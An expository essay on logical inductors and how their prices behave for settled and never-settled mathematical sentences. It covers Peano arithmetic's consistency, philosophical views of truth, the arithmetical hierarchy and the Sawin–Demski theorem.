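# Claims that are never settled and the limits of convergence to truth

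## Settlement and how a logical inductor learns

A logical inductor is a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them day by day as proofs arrive. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) defined the idea in *Logical Induction* and gave an algorithm that meets the definition. They treat each probability as the price of a share that is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70 percent.

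Bets of this kind have to be settled. A claim is settled when a final answer establishes whether it is true, and those who bet on it are paid or corrected. A horse race settles in minutes and a weather forecast in a day or so, but many claims never settle. For example, nobody will ever learn what a particular stranger was thinking on a train in 1950. A method that learns from answers can still assign a probability to such a claim. Logical induction gives an unusually precise account of what that probability is worth, because its theorems separate the constraints on prices that depend on settlement from those that hold without it.

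### Not yet settled and never settled

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, went unsettled for 167 years. Garrabrant and colleagues open their paper with it, alongside the twin prime conjecture, as an example of a statement with "quite a bit of evidence" but no proof. It was still unproven on 12 August 2026, when Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the AI model Claude had made progress only on a related problem. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof consisting of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

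The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, certify the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dated the next day. They had confirmed that the library states the hypothesis correctly, that Alpöge's code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent proof checkers accept the proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without error. Together, these checks settle the hypothesis about as cleanly as possible.

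The twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, was still open in September 2026. 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, interviewed the OpenAI researcher Weijie Su, who had just used AI to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 186 of each other. Yitang Zhang proved the first such bound, 70 million, in 2013, and the record had been 246 since 2014. Su thought a proof of the conjecture was still far off, because the method behind these bounds runs into a structural obstacle well before the bound reaches 2.

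Before November, the two conjectures looked alike to anyone betting on them. Both had resisted proof for well over a century, and nobody could tell from the length of the wait whether either would ever be settled. It helps to ask what kind of evidence could bear on a claim.

A claim is verifiable if, supposing it is true, something will eventually show that it is. "This bridge will collapse one day" is verifiable because, if it is true, people will see the bridge fall. If it is false, they can never rule it out. A claim is falsifiable if, supposing it is false, something will eventually show that it is. "This bridge will never collapse" is falsifiable because it is the denial of a verifiable claim. Some claims, such as "it will rain on this bridge tomorrow", are both, so they will be settled whether they are true or false. Others are neither. If nobody counted the people who crossed the bridge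 on the day it opened, nothing will ever show whether "an even number of people crossed that day" is true or false, although it is certainly one or the other.

The same labels apply to mathematics. "This computer program eventually stops" is verifiable, since one can run the program and wait, and "this program never stops" is falsifiable. The Riemann hypothesis was falsifiable, because a long enough calculation would have found a counterexample if it were false. Its form did not guarantee a proof if it was true, but it was proved anyway. The labels therefore describe which answers are certain to arrive, and other answers remain possible. The twin prime conjecture is neither verifiable nor falsifiable, since no finite search could confirm or refute it, though a proof could still settle it.

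### Prices, proofs and traders

Ordinary probability theory does not allow doubt about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from "1+1=2", as every mathematical truth does. Under the laws of probability, a consequence must be at least as probable as whatever it follows from. Anyone who obeyed those laws perfectly would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2, without having calculated anything.

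The classical defence of the laws of probability rests on the Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money for one side however things turn out. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) observe in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that a bookmaker can make such a book by knowing just one logical fact that the other side doesn't, so avoiding every such book would require knowing all of logic. They propose a weaker requirement, which allows prices to be wrong, even foolishly wrong, for a while, provided that no betting strategy with limited computing power can keep profiting from them for ever.

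On each day n, the procedure publishes a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence of a formal language. This is like filling in one column a day of a spreadsheet that has a row for each sentence and a column for each day.

A logical inductor gets its answers from a deductive process, a growing list of proved sentences from which nothing is ever removed. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The 2016 paper also illustrates the process with a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a curated database, which the events of November 2026 closely resembled.

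A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares in sentences. Each day it takes the date and the history of prices as input and outputs a set of orders. In one example from the paper, a trader buys four shares of "1+1=2" at 90 cents, sells three shares of "1+1≠2" at 5 cents, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents, for a net cost of $2.47. Traders must be efficiently computable, meaning the time needed to compute the orders for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n.

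Traders' orders must also vary continuously with the prices, because otherwise there may be no price at which trading stops. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A strategy that bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or above would trade at every price. If the strategy's orders instead shrink smoothly as the price moves, there is a price between its buying and selling prices at which it does neither.

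### Plausible worlds and exploitation

A share has no definite value until a proof settles its sentence, so Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every plausible world. A plausible world assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything proved so far. Early on, there are plausible worlds in which 1+1=3, because the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" don't rule them out. Each theorem the deductive process lists removes the worlds in which it is false. In any one world, a trader's net worth is the cash received minus the cash spent, plus a dollar for each share bought in a sentence true in that world and minus a dollar for each such share sold.

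A trader exploits a market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, as valued in the worlds that are plausible on each day. In the paper's example, a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Suppose, for concreteness, that the proof arrives on day 100.

| Day | Shares held | Paid so far | Net worth where "1+1=2" is true | Net worth where it is false |
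|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | $25.00 | +$25.00 | −$25.00 |
| 99 | 99 | $49.50 | +$49.50 | −$49.50 |
| 100 | 100 | $50.00 | +$50.00 | no such world left |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $500.00 | +$500.00 | no such world left |

The trader's worst plausible loss over all time is $49.50, and from day 100 its net worth is half a dollar times the number of days, which grows without limit. So the trader exploits the market, and a market with this price is not a logical inductor. If the proof took a million days, the trader would still exploit the market, because its possible loss would approach half a million dollars but stay bounded, and its gains afterwards would be unlimited.

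The purchases in this example amount to exploitation only because the process settles the sentence. If the process had never listed the sentence or its negation, worlds where the sentence is true and worlds where it is false would both have stayed plausible, and the entry in the last column would have kept falling by 50 cents a day.

A trader can, however, profit from sentences that never pay out individually if a link between them is settled. Let A and B be two sentences that the theory cannot prove, although it can prove "A or B". A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for a total of five dollars. Once "A or B" joins the list, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the holdings are worth at least ten dollars and the trader is at least five dollars ahead. If the trader can repeat the purchase without end at those prices, the trader exploits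 the market.

A logical inductor is a sequence of prices on sentences that no efficiently computable trader can exploit, relative to a given deductive process. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

The proof constructs a logical inductor that has to defeat infinitely many traders at once. It begins by listing the traders, one for every pairing of a computer program with a polynomial time limit. On day n, each trader runs its program for as long as the limit allows. If the program has produced a valid set of orders by then, the trader uses them; otherwise it makes no trade. The list includes every efficiently computable trader.

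Some of these traders would lose unlimited amounts, which would spoil any attempt to combine them. So the algorithm gives each trader a budget of b dollars and scales down the trader's orders wherever they could take its net worth below −b in some plausible world. This doesn't affect a trader whose possible losses never reach b. An exploiting trader has bounded losses by definition, so some budget is large enough to leave its orders unchanged.

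The algorithm then pools the traders, with one copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget. The copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2^−(k+b), so later traders and bigger budgets count for less. For example, trader 1 with one dollar has weight 1/4, and trader 3 with two dollars has weight 1/32. These weights ensure that the pool never loses more than two dollars in any plausible world. If a single trader exploited the market, the pool would too, because it would hold a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains and lose at most two dollars on everyone else.

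The algorithm must then choose prices at which the pool gains almost nothing. It knows how the pool would respond to any prices. It can therefore define an adjustment that raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the pool would buy at that price, or lowers it by the number the pool would sell, while keeping the result between 0 and 1. Because orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. For example, if the pool would buy 0.6 − p shares of a sentence at price p, the fixed price is 60 cents, where it buys none. If the pool would buy at every price, the fixed price is one dollar, and nobody can gain by paying a dollar for something worth at most a dollar. Likewise, at the fixed prices the pool sells a sentence only if its price is zero, so it cannot gain by selling.

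A computer cannot always find such a point exactly, so the algorithm searches through rational prices until it finds some at which the pool's trade on day n gains at most 2 to the power −n dollars in any world. Over all days, these gains total at most one dollar, so the pool does not exploit the market, and neither does any trader in it.

Theorems affect prices only through the traders' budgets, because the price-setting step does not use the list of theorems. When a sentence is proved, the proof rules out the worlds in which traders who had bought it were poor, so those traders can place larger orders than their budgets would otherwise have allowed. Traders who had only sold the sentence cannot place larger orders as a result, because the worlds in which they lose money were plausible before the proof and remain plausible after it. The next day's prices have to accommodate the buyers' larger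 orders. The algorithm learns as strategies that settlement has rewarded gain betting power.

### What settlement guarantees

If the deductive process eventually lists a sentence, the price of that sentence must converge to one dollar. If the price settled at 95 cents instead, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a share every day for a sure gain of 5 cents per share. By a symmetric argument, the price of a refuted sentence converges to zero.

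Garrabrant and colleagues admit that this is a weak achievement on its own. A simple procedure could match it by pricing every sentence at zero and changing the price to one dollar whenever a proof is found. Logical inductors are interesting because of how they price sentences before a proof is found.

The central result here is provability induction. If an efficient program can write out a sequence of sentences, and every one of them is a theorem, then the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to one dollar as n grows. This holds however late the proofs arrive. The deductive process might take one day to prove the first sentence, ten days to prove the second and a hundred to prove the third, falling further behind with each one, and the prices would still converge.

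Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no general proof of this exists. Running the program on a particular input proves the claim for that input, but this may take an immense time. Writing down the sentence "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2" takes almost none. A logical inductor will therefore come to price each such sentence close to a dollar by day n, long before the run has finished. "Logical Induction" compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could reasonably trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's next unproved formula after checking enough of the earlier ones.

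The argument again uses a trader. It waits until the price of the nth sentence on some day n is below, say, 95 cents, buys one share, and holds it until the proof arrives. Then it looks for the next such bargain. It never has more than a dollar at risk, and each completed round earns at least 5 cents. If bargains kept appearing for ever, its gains would have no limit, so in a logical inductor the bargains must eventually stop. A late proof only delays the trader's next purchase, but if a proof never came, the trader would hold its one share for ever and collect nothing.

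A logical inductor sets different prices for sequences that mix true and false sentences. An example is a sequence of claims that particular digits of π, at astronomically distant positions, are 7s. A long enough calculation would settle each claim. If no efficient method predicts the digits, a logical inductor learns to price the nth claim at about 10 cents on day n, and moves the price to a dollar or zero only much later.

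All of these results concern what happens eventually, and the theory gives no useful bound on how long that takes. For single theorems, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable bound can exist. Such a bound would give, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of a dollar if the sentence is a theorem. One could then take any sentence and search in parallel for a proof and for a case where the price violates the bound. Exactly one search would succeed, because a theorem's price never violates the bound, while the price of any other sentence converges to less than a dollar and so eventually violates it for a small enough margin. The searches would therefore decide what is provable, which is impossible for any consistent theory with enough arithmetic to describe computations. The same limit applies to provability induction, because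 a sequence that repeats one theorem for ever is easy to generate.

The early prices don't have to be sensible either. The paper includes a proof that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after its prices are changed on finitely many days, so its prices for the first million days could be nonsense. If the deductive process will one day list Alpöge's proof, the price of the Riemann hypothesis must converge to a dollar. But the criterion sets no minimum for that price on the day before the proof appears, or for any fixed number of days after it.

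## A sentence that can be neither proved nor refuted

"Peano arithmetic is consistent" means that no proof from its axioms ends in a contradiction such as 0=1. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so Peano arithmetic cannot prove this sentence. It cannot refute the sentence either, because all its theorems are true of the whole numbers and a refutation would prove a false one. A sentence that a theory can neither prove nor refute is independent of that theory.

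Few mathematicians doubt that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Gerhard Gentzen proved it in 1936 with a form of induction that goes beyond Peano arithmetic, and ZFC, the standard list of axioms for set theory, also proves it. A logical inductor that learned from the theorems of ZFC would eventually price the consistency sentence at a dollar. If it learns only from the theorems of Peano arithmetic, the sentence is never settled, and the only guarantees that apply to its price are those that hold for unsettled sentences.

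### Why the price stops moving

In a logical inductor, the price of every sentence converges, whether or not the deductive process ever lists the sentence. Suppose the price of the consistency sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever. A trader could repeatedly buy one share below 40 cents and sell it above 60. Each round earns more than 20 cents and leaves the trader holding no shares, so it doesn't matter whether the share ever pays out. The trader risks at most 40 cents, and its gains have no limit. A logical inductor rules out such gains, and the same strategy works for any two prices, so the price can't keep swinging between them forever.

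In the full proof by Garrabrant and colleagues, the trader never holds more than one share. Without this cap, a trader might buy ten shares during one low period, a hundred during the next and a thousand during the one after. It would profit on every batch, but its possible losses would grow without limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market.

### What coherence fixes

Limit prices also obey the laws of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues derive this from three conditions that Haim Gaifman set out in 1964. Every provable sentence must have a limit price of 1, and every refutable sentence a limit price of 0. If the theory proves that two sentences cannot both be true, the limit price of the sentence "one or the other is true" must equal the sum of their limit prices.

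A trader enforces the last condition by arbitrage, which means buying something at a low price and selling its equivalent at a higher one. Suppose A and B exclude each other, but A costs 30 cents, B costs 20 cents and "A or B" costs 60 cents. The trader sells a share of "A or B", buys one share each of A and B, and keeps 10 cents. Once A and B are proved to exclude each other, the shares cancel out in every plausible world, and the trader can repeat the deal daily.

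These conditions make the limit prices a probability distribution over all the complete and consistent extensions of the theory. They can also constrain how the limit prices of sentences that never settle relate to each other. For example, Peano arithmetic proves that if ZFC is consistent, then Peano arithmetic is consistent. The limit price of "ZFC is consistent" therefore can't be higher than that of "Peano arithmetic is consistent", even though the process never lists either sentence.

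The earlier example of A at 20 cents and B at 30 cents, where the theory proves "A or B" but neither part, shows how far this goes. Let A be "Peano arithmetic is consistent" and let B be its negation. Exactly one of them is true in every plausible world, so the two prices must rise until they total a dollar. Nothing in the argument determines how they divide the extra 50 cents. Prices of 40 and 60 cents leave the arbitrageur no profit, and neither do 95 and 5, or 5 and 95. (If A and B could both be true, the total would exceed a dollar by the price of "A and B".)

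Since A is true, a price of 95 cents for it is more accurate than a price of 5 cents. But a trader who knew this could not exploit the lower price by buying a share every day, because worlds in which A is false would stay plausible, and the trader's losses in those worlds would grow without limit.

The arbitrageur doesn't need to know what the sentences mean. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if one numbers the basic sentences of arithmetic, the algorithm receives only statements like "8517 is false" and "92305 or 19666 is true" from the deductive process. It learns the links between sentences from these statements, often well before any proof. In another of their examples, an efficient program generates groups of seven sentences, with exactly three true sentences in each group. The prices in each group come to total about three dollars long before the inductor can identify the true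 ones.

### Why the price never reaches a dollar

The limit price of an independent sentence lies strictly between 0 and 1, a property that Garrabrant and colleagues call non-dogmatism. Their proof uses a trader with one dollar to spend. The trader spends 50 cents on a share when the price falls to 50 cents, then 25 cents on another when the price falls to 25 cents, and keeps spending half of its remaining money each time the price halves.

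| Price has fallen to | Shares held | Total spent | Net worth if the sentence is true | Net worth if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 1 | $0.50 | +$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| 25 cents | 2 | $0.75 | +$1.25 | −$0.75 |
| 12.5 cents | 3 | $0.875 | +$2.125 | −$0.875 |
| about 0.1 cents | 10 | $0.999 | +$9.001 | −$0.999 |

If the sentence's price went to zero, the trader would accumulate shares without limit while never spending more than a dollar in total. No theorem refutes the sentence, so worlds in which it is true remain plausible, and in those worlds the trader's wealth is unlimited. The trader would therefore exploit the market, even though it never collects a payout, so the price cannot go to zero. By the same argument, the price of "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" also stays above zero, so the price of the consistency sentence stays below a dollar forever, even though that sentence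 is true.

Garrabrant and colleagues, in their shorter 2017 account, point out that this result lets a reasoner take on a new assumption later, which is a reason to want it even if one doesn't care about profits that exist only in impossible worlds. The probability of X given Y is the probability of "X and Y" divided by that of Y, so it is undefined if Y has probability zero. With a positive limit price, one can assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and the resulting conditional prices form a logical inductor for the enlarged theory. The same holds if one assumes that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, which is false but leads to no contradiction.

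A further theorem, the Occam bound, restricts how close the limit price can come to 0 or 1. Let κ be the complexity of a sentence, which is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that writes it out. There is a positive constant C such that the limit price of every independent sentence lies between C × 2^−κ and 1 − C × 2^−κ. Ten extra bits of complexity reduce the lower bound by a factor of 1,024.

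The proof uses a trader who buys up to k+1 shares of any sentence priced below 2^−κ/(k+1). This trader spends at most 2^−κ dollars on each sentence and at most a dollar in total. If some sentence broke the bound for C = 1/(2k+2), the trader would own k+1 shares bought for at most a dollar, and would be at least k dollars ahead in some plausible world. If no C worked, this would happen for every k, and one trader could imitate a selection of these traders on a shrinking scale and have unlimited possible gains.

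The bound is very loose. Even if C were 1, a sentence with a complexity of 100 bits could have any limit price from about 10^−30 to 1 − 10^−30. The range is also symmetric, so the bound doesn't favour an independent sentence over its negation.

There is also no single measure of simplicity. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, examines a forecasting method that gives more weight to sequences that short programs can produce. In most programming languages, an endless row of zeros has a shorter program than ten zeros followed by endless ones, but in a sufficiently odd language the reverse is true. Defenders of the method reply that forecasters who start from different languages come to agree as data arrive. Neth argues that this can fail for versions of the method that a computer could run. The reply is even weaker for an independent sentence, because no observation ever settles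 it. The bound still holds when the language changes, though with a different constant C, but different inductors may favour different answers within it.

### Every finite version, without the general claim

Peano arithmetic proves that no proof of a contradiction from its axioms has a thousand symbols or fewer, because one can check every string up to that length. The same holds for a million symbols or any other number. By provability induction, a logical inductor learns these finite versions long before the strings could all be checked. By day n, it assigns a price close to a dollar to the claim that no proof of a contradiction has 2^(2^n) symbols or fewer, and the same is true for any other computable function of n.

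In the same way, an inductor that sees only theorems of Peano arithmetic learns the finite versions of the consistency of a stronger theory such as ZFC, if that theory is consistent. Given an efficiently generated sequence of inconsistent theories, it learns to price "the nth theory is inconsistent" close to a dollar by day n, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long. So it does not simply trust every theory until a contradiction appears.

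Suppose the price of the general claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent converges to 70 cents. The remaining 30 percent of the probability belongs to worlds in which a proof of a contradiction exists, but its length is greater than 1, 2, 3 and every other ordinary number. Such "non-standard" numbers satisfy all the axioms of Peano arithmetic, so no theorem rules them out. Gaifman wanted a reasoner to become certain of a general claim after seeing every instance of it, but Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no computable method can do this while also being non-dogmatic and even weakly coherent.

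This doubt can also affect the inductor's beliefs about itself. *Logical Inductors that trust their limits* (Garrabrant, 2016) modifies the algorithm to set all prices to zero permanently if the listed theorems ever contradict one another. This never happens, because Peano arithmetic is consistent, but the change allows Peano arithmetic to prove that the limit prices exist, since either they converge in the usual way or they are all zero.

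Peano arithmetic proves that the inductor's price for a tautology, such as "it is raining or it is not raining", tends to a dollar if Peano arithmetic is consistent and to zero if it isn't. The inductor's expectation of that limit therefore tends to its limit price for "Peano arithmetic is consistent". With that price at 70 cents, the inductor ends up pricing the tautology at almost a dollar while its expectation of the tautology's final price is 70 cents. Garrabrant left open whether some other logical inductor avoids this mismatch.

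### Scoring prices against answers

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80 percent of the days for which the forecast was 80 percent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove several calibration results for efficiently generated sequences of sentences. Each result assumes that the sentences are decidable, meaning that the theory proves or refutes each one.

| Result | Guarantee | Answers it requires |
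|---|---|---|
| Recurring calibration | Among sentences priced near 80 cents, the proportion of true ones tends to about 80 percent, if it tends to anything | Every sentence is decidable |
| Recurring unbiasedness | On any selection of sentences that an efficient rule makes from the prices, the average error tends to zero, if it tends to anything | Every sentence is decidable |
| Learning pseudorandom frequencies | If no such rule can select sentences that are true unusually often, prices tend to the overall frequency of truth | Every sentence is decidable |
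| Unbiasedness from feedback | The average error tends to zero even if the overall frequency of truth keeps swinging | Every sentence is decidable, and earlier answers are available before the next prediction |

The results would be false without this assumption. They compare a price with a target of 1 if the sentence is provable and 0 otherwise. Take a sequence that repeats "Peano arithmetic is consistent" every day. The sentence is not provable, so the target is always 0, and if the price tends to 70 cents, the average error tends to 0.7. The target is also always 0 for a sequence that repeats the negation, although one of the two sentences must be true. One could use truth values as targets instead, but the inductor would have no access to them.

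Even if every sentence can be decided, the average error of predictions may never settle if the answers come late. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a sequence of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the sentences in each block are all true or all false depending on whether one remote digit of π is even. If nobody can predict the digits efficiently, 50 cents is the right price for each sentence. But after a block of a billion true sentences, about nine-tenths or more of all the sentences so far are true, and after a block of ten billion false ones, most are false, so the average error keeps swinging for ever. It does converge to zero over a selection of sentences spaced far enough apart for a computer to work out each answer before the next prediction is due.

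### Two inductors with different limits

The logical induction criterion permits changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, but this cannot change a limit price. A limit depends only on long-run prices, and the prices after the last changed day are the original ones.

This derivation uses only definitions and theorems from Garrabrant and colleagues, but the derivation itself is not theirs. We add to the language of arithmetic a symbol b that stands for a whole sentence and combines with other sentences only through "and", "or" and "not". The deductive process never lists a sentence containing b. Suppose a logical inductor gives b a limit price of 0.7. We define a second price table that gives each sentence the inductor's price for the same sentence with "not b" in place of b. For example, the second table's price for "b and Goldbach's conjecture" is the inductor's price for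 "not b and Goldbach's conjecture".

Suppose a trader could exploit the second table. Another trader could then imitate it in the first table by replacing b with "not b" in every order and paying the same prices. In any plausible world, the imitator's holdings are worth the same as the original trader's holdings in the world that differs only in whether b is true. That other world is also plausible, because no listed theorem mentions b. The two traders therefore have the same range of possible gains and losses, so the imitator exploits the first table. This is a contradiction, because the first table is a logical inductor and no trader can exploit one. The second table must therefore also be a logical inductor, and its limit price for b is 0.3.

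If the limit price of b is exactly 0.5, the swap does not change it, and the argument needs more symbols of the same kind. Ten such symbols have 1,024 possible truth assignments. If two of these have different limit prices, the imitation argument works as before, with those two assignments exchanged throughout the table. It would fail only if the inductor gave all the assignments equal probability, however many symbols there were.

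A theorem called uniform non-dogmatism rules this out. If a computer can list a sequence of sentences that are all consistent together with the theory, then their limit prices are all at least some fixed positive number. The theorem applies to the sequence "b1", "b1 and b2", "b1 and b2 and b3" and so on. An even spread would price these at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, eventually falling below any positive number.

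The swap does not by itself cover arithmetical sentences. The process never lists "Peano arithmetic is consistent" or its negation, but it does list theorems that connect the sentence to others. Swapping the sentence with its negation would turn "if ZFC is consistent, Peano arithmetic is consistent" into "if ZFC is consistent, Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", which is not a theorem, so some of the swapped worlds would not be plausible.

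A second step, also not taken from the paper, does change the limit price of an arithmetic sentence. Suppose b has a limit price of 0.7, the consistency sentence has a limit price of 0.6, and the inductor treats them as independent. Then "both true" has a limit price of 0.42 and "both false" has 0.12. Now assume that b is true exactly if Peano arithmetic is consistent, which leaves only these two cases. The limit price of consistency becomes 0.42/0.54, or about 0.78. If instead b is true exactly if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, it becomes 0.18/0.46, or about 0.39.

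Neither assumption restricts arithmetic, because b can take whatever truth value the assumption requires. Conditional prices form a logical inductor, so each set of new prices for the arithmetical sentences is also a logical inductor relative to the original list of theorems. (If the numbers happened to leave the price unchanged, using several symbols would change it, again by uniform non-dogmatism.) Two logical inductors can therefore disagree for ever about whether Peano arithmetic is consistent, even if they always receive the same proofs.

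### Whether there is a truth to miss

A proof is a finite string of symbols, and either some proof derives a contradiction from the Peano axioms or none does. On this ordinary view, a limit price of 39 cents for the consistency sentence is further from the truth than one of 78 cents, even though both are unexploitable. Philosophers disagree about whether every independent sentence is true or false in this way.

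The standard test case is the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel showed in the late 1930s that ZFC cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC cannot prove it. A logical inductor over ZFC would therefore assign it a limit price strictly between 0 and 1.

Gödel was a realist about sets. He argued in 1947 that if the axioms describe a definite reality, the continuum hypothesis is true or false in that reality, and its independence shows only that the description is incomplete. New axioms might complete it, and mathematicians could come to accept them for their fruitful consequences. The most serious objection is that the search for such axioms has not converged. Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay showed in 1967 that the large cardinal axioms, the most natural candidates, do not settle the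 hypothesis. Hugh Woodin, a leading figure in the search, first argued for principles that make it false and later for one that makes it true.

Joel David Hamkins, a pluralist, argued in 2012 that there are many universes of sets, and that the continuum hypothesis holds in some and fails in others. Set theorists know in detail how to build both kinds. In Hamkins's view this knowledge already answers the question, and any new axiom that settled it one way would wrongly rule out universes that mathematicians understand well. If he is right, prices of 70 and 30 cents for the hypothesis could be equally good, because there is no single fact to measure them against.

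A realist can reply that all of this experience is compatible with one universe that contains many smaller models. Pluralism is also hard to confine to sets, because some models of Peano arithmetic contain a non-standard "proof" of a contradiction. If every model had equal standing, there would be no fact about whether Peano arithmetic is consistent, yet pluralists rely on an ordinary notion of finite proof to state their own results. Solomon Feferman took a middle position. He held that the whole numbers are definite enough for every arithmetical sentence to be true or false, but that the idea of an arbitrary set of whole numbers is too vague to settle the continuum hypothesis. His position fits the two cases best, because anyone who can say what a proof is already has a definite idea of a finite string.

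Michael Dummett's objection to unverifiable truths applies well beyond mathematics. Dummett argued that understanding a sentence is an ability that speakers can display in using it. They can show that they know what would establish the sentence, but not that they grasp a condition that might hold without anyone ever being able to tell. He concluded that a sentence can be true only if something could in principle establish it, and that nobody is entitled to assume that every sentence is true or false. One of his examples is "Jones was brave", said of a dead man who never faced danger. The consistency of Peano arithmetic meets Dummett's requirement, since Gentzen's proof establishes it by other means.

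Frederic Fitch published an argument in 1963 against the principle that every truth can be known. Suppose an even number of people crossed a bridge on its opening day and nobody ever knows it. Then "the number was even, and nobody ever knows it" is true. But nobody could know that whole sentence, because knowing its first half would make its second half false. So if there are any unknown truths, some truths are unknowable. Dummett answered in 2001 by restricting the principle to basic statements and building up the truth of complex ones from those. This blocks the contradiction, but the restriction needs an independent justification.

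Charles Sanders Peirce proposed in 1878 that truth is the opinion on which all investigators are destined to agree in the end. He saw that facts lost to history pose a problem, since no amount of further study will recover, for example, how many people were on a bridge at some past moment. He answered that nobody can be sure in advance that a question would remain unanswered if inquiry continued long enough. That is a fair warning about old conjectures, but it is a weak answer for the bridge, where the traces may be gone.

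Logical inductors raise a different difficulty for Peirce's definition, which requires investigators to converge on the same opinion. Each inductor's probability for a sentence converges to a limit, but different inductors can reach different limits on sentences that can be neither proved nor refuted, so convergence alone does not determine a truth. The theorems guarantee the same limit only for sentences that the deductive process proves or refutes.

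Peirce's later writings suggest a better defence, which is to define truth as what inquiry would have found under the right conditions. On this definition, the claim about the number is true or false even though no one counted, because someone standing on the bridge on opening day could have. But the claim then depends on another that nobody can check, about the result of a count that never took place. If that count would have come out even, the obvious explanation is that an even number of people crossed, which is the fact the definition was supposed to explain.

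## Claims that stack "for all" on "there exists"

"Peano arithmetic is consistent" is a claim about every proof, so a single proof of a contradiction would refute it. Likewise, if a computer program runs forever, one appearance of output X would refute the claim "it never gives output X". But suppose the program sometimes fails, and the claim is "after every error it eventually recovers". This says that for every error there exists a later recovery. Watching the program can't establish or refute that, because the next error may be permanent, and a program that has been stuck for a year may recover tomorrow.

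### The arithmetical hierarchy

Logicians rank claims like these by how often they alternate between "for all" and "there exists". This ranking is called the arithmetical hierarchy. Its lowest level contains claims that a calculation of known length can check. Putting "there exists" in front of such a claim makes a Σ1 ("sigma-one") claim, and "for all" makes a Π1 ("pi-one") claim. "For all" in front of a Σ1 claim makes a Π2 claim, "there exists" in front of a Π1 claim makes a Σ2 claim, and so on.

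| Claim about the program | Form | Level | What watching could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gives output X within 1,000 steps | finite check | 0 | confirm or refute it |
| It gives output X at some point | there exists | Σ1 | confirm it |
| It never gives output X | for all | Π1 | refute it |
| There is an error from which it never recovers | there exists, for all | Σ2 | neither |
| After every error it eventually recovers | for all, there exists | Π2 | neither |
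| Its error rate tends to zero | for all, there exists, for all | Π3 | neither |

The twin prime conjecture is a Π2 claim, since it means that for every number there exists a larger pair of primes that differ by 2. A proof can settle a claim at any level. For example, somebody might prove from a simple program's code that the program always recovers.

Adding a deadline lowers a claim's level. "After every error the program recovers within an hour" is Π1, because an outage of 61 minutes refutes it. It is also stronger than the claim without a deadline, and may be false of a program that always recovers eventually.

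A simple method eventually gives the right answer for Π1 claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* describes an ornithologist who, after seeing the first black raven, guesses that all ravens are black and keeps that guess unless a raven of another colour turns up. If the ornithologist eventually sees every raven, the guess changes at most once and ends up correct.

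No such method works for all Π2 claims. For any method of guessing, some program stays in error until the method guesses "it will never recover", then recovers and fails again. If the method makes that guess infinitely often, the program recovers from every failure and the method never settles on the truth. If it does so only finitely often, the program ends up stuck in error while the method keeps predicting a recovery.

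### The Sawin–Demski theorem

A reasoner that hedges with probabilities can still end up giving very low probabilities to true claims, as Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in July 2013. Their result came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which released it in 2014 and announced it in *New report*. The theorem concerns a reasoner whose probabilities converge and can be computed day by day. It assumes that the probability of every true Π1 claim converges to 1 and that the limits satisfy some modest coherence conditions. Under these assumptions, some short, true Π2 claims have limiting probabilities arbitrarily close to 0.

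The following program, R, shows why. Each day, R calculates the reasoner's probability for the claim "R recovers after every error". (A standard technique lets programs refer to their own code.) R starts in an error state. On any day when the probability is below 1 percent, R recovers and then immediately returns to the error state. On all other days, it stays in the error state.

Suppose R got stuck for good. Then from some day onwards, the reasoner's probability for "R recovers after every error" would be at least 1 percent every day. That is a true Π1 claim, so the reasoner would become certain of it. The claim implies that R never recovers again, so by coherence the probability would have to go to zero. It would then fall below 1 percent, and R would recover, which contradicts the supposition.

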